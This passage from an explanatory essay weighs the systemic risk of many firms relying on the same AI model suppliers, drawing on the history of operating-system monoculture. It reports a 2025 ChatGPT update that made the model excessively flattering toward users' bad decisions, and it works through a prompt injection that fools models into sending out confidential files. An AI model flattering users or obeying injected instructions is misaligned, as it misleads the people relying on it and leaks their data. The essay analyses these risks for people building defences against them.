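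Insurers have good reason to care because correlated losses are expensive to cover. The study suggests watching for higher premiums, lower limits and new exclusions as early signs that AI risks are becoming uninsurable. By that measure, insurers were not yet alarmed in August 2026. Cueto cites a Reuters report from that month that insurers including QBE and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI instead of adding exclusions.

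### How AI models differ from operating systems

The comparison with Windows is useful but imperfect, because a company that hosts a model on its own servers can correct a fault for all its customers at once. Those customers don't have to install a patch, as Slammer's victims had to. Models that people download and run themselves are more like ordinary software, since their makers cannot correct the copies.

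Central control can also spread a fault to everyone. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and made it excessively flattering, even when users described bad decisions. Tests before release had not stopped the update, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. That is fast compared with most patching, but hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every week. Customers can sometimes avoid such changes by keeping an older version, but only until the supplier retires it.

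Customers can usually change models faster than they can change operating systems. A program sends text to a model and receives text back, so connecting it to a competitor's model may take little new code. Customers still have to test the new model on their own work and often have to rewrite their instructions. The other suppliers may also have too little spare capacity in an emergency. If spending is a rough guide to use, the others would have to handle two-thirds more work than usual if the supplier with 40 per cent of the market failed.

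Two companies that use the same model may give it different instructions, documents and tools, so it can behave differently for each, much as Ranum argued that his computer was not "just Windows". Geer's reply still applies, because such a difference protects a company only if it interferes with the particular attack or error. Different instructions will not help if the model has learned a false version of a fact that both companies need.

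Automated diversification, which varies a program's internals but not its behaviour, has no obvious equivalent for AI models. Jailbreaks and errors of judgement depend on the model's behaviour, so moving its weights around in memory would not affect them. Training a separate model for every customer would cost far too much.

Finally, a model's bad judgements may be harder to notice than a crashed computer. A bank whose model wrongly refuses 2 per cent of good borrowers loses their business without seeing that they would have repaid. If other banks' models refuse the same people, the bank cannot find the mistake by comparing its decisions with theirs.

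### What a second supplier changes

The case for using several suppliers is strongest for outages. Suppose each of two suppliers is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down together for less than one hour a year. If a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from shared infrastructure, both are down together for about 9.5 hours. That is roughly ten times the figure for independent outages, but still much less than 88 hours. To get this benefit, the company has to keep the second connection working and make sure that the second supplier is not reselling the first one's model.

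Whether a second model helps against attacks depends on how the company combines the two. Suppose a prompt injection has a 10 per cent chance of fooling each model and a 5 per cent chance of fooling both. If either model can send out confidential files, the attacker succeeds 15 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent with one model. If both must approve before anything leaves the company, the attacker succeeds 5 per cent of the time. That would fall to 1 per cent if the models failed independently.

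A second model protects least reliably against errors of judgement, particularly if it is as good as the first. The measurements support using it to find disagreements, but agreement between two models is much weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement between two independent experts. Bishop advises engineers to prefer protection that works on a different principle, which is useful here too. For example, looking up the statute is a better check on a legal answer than asking another model that learned from many of the same texts.
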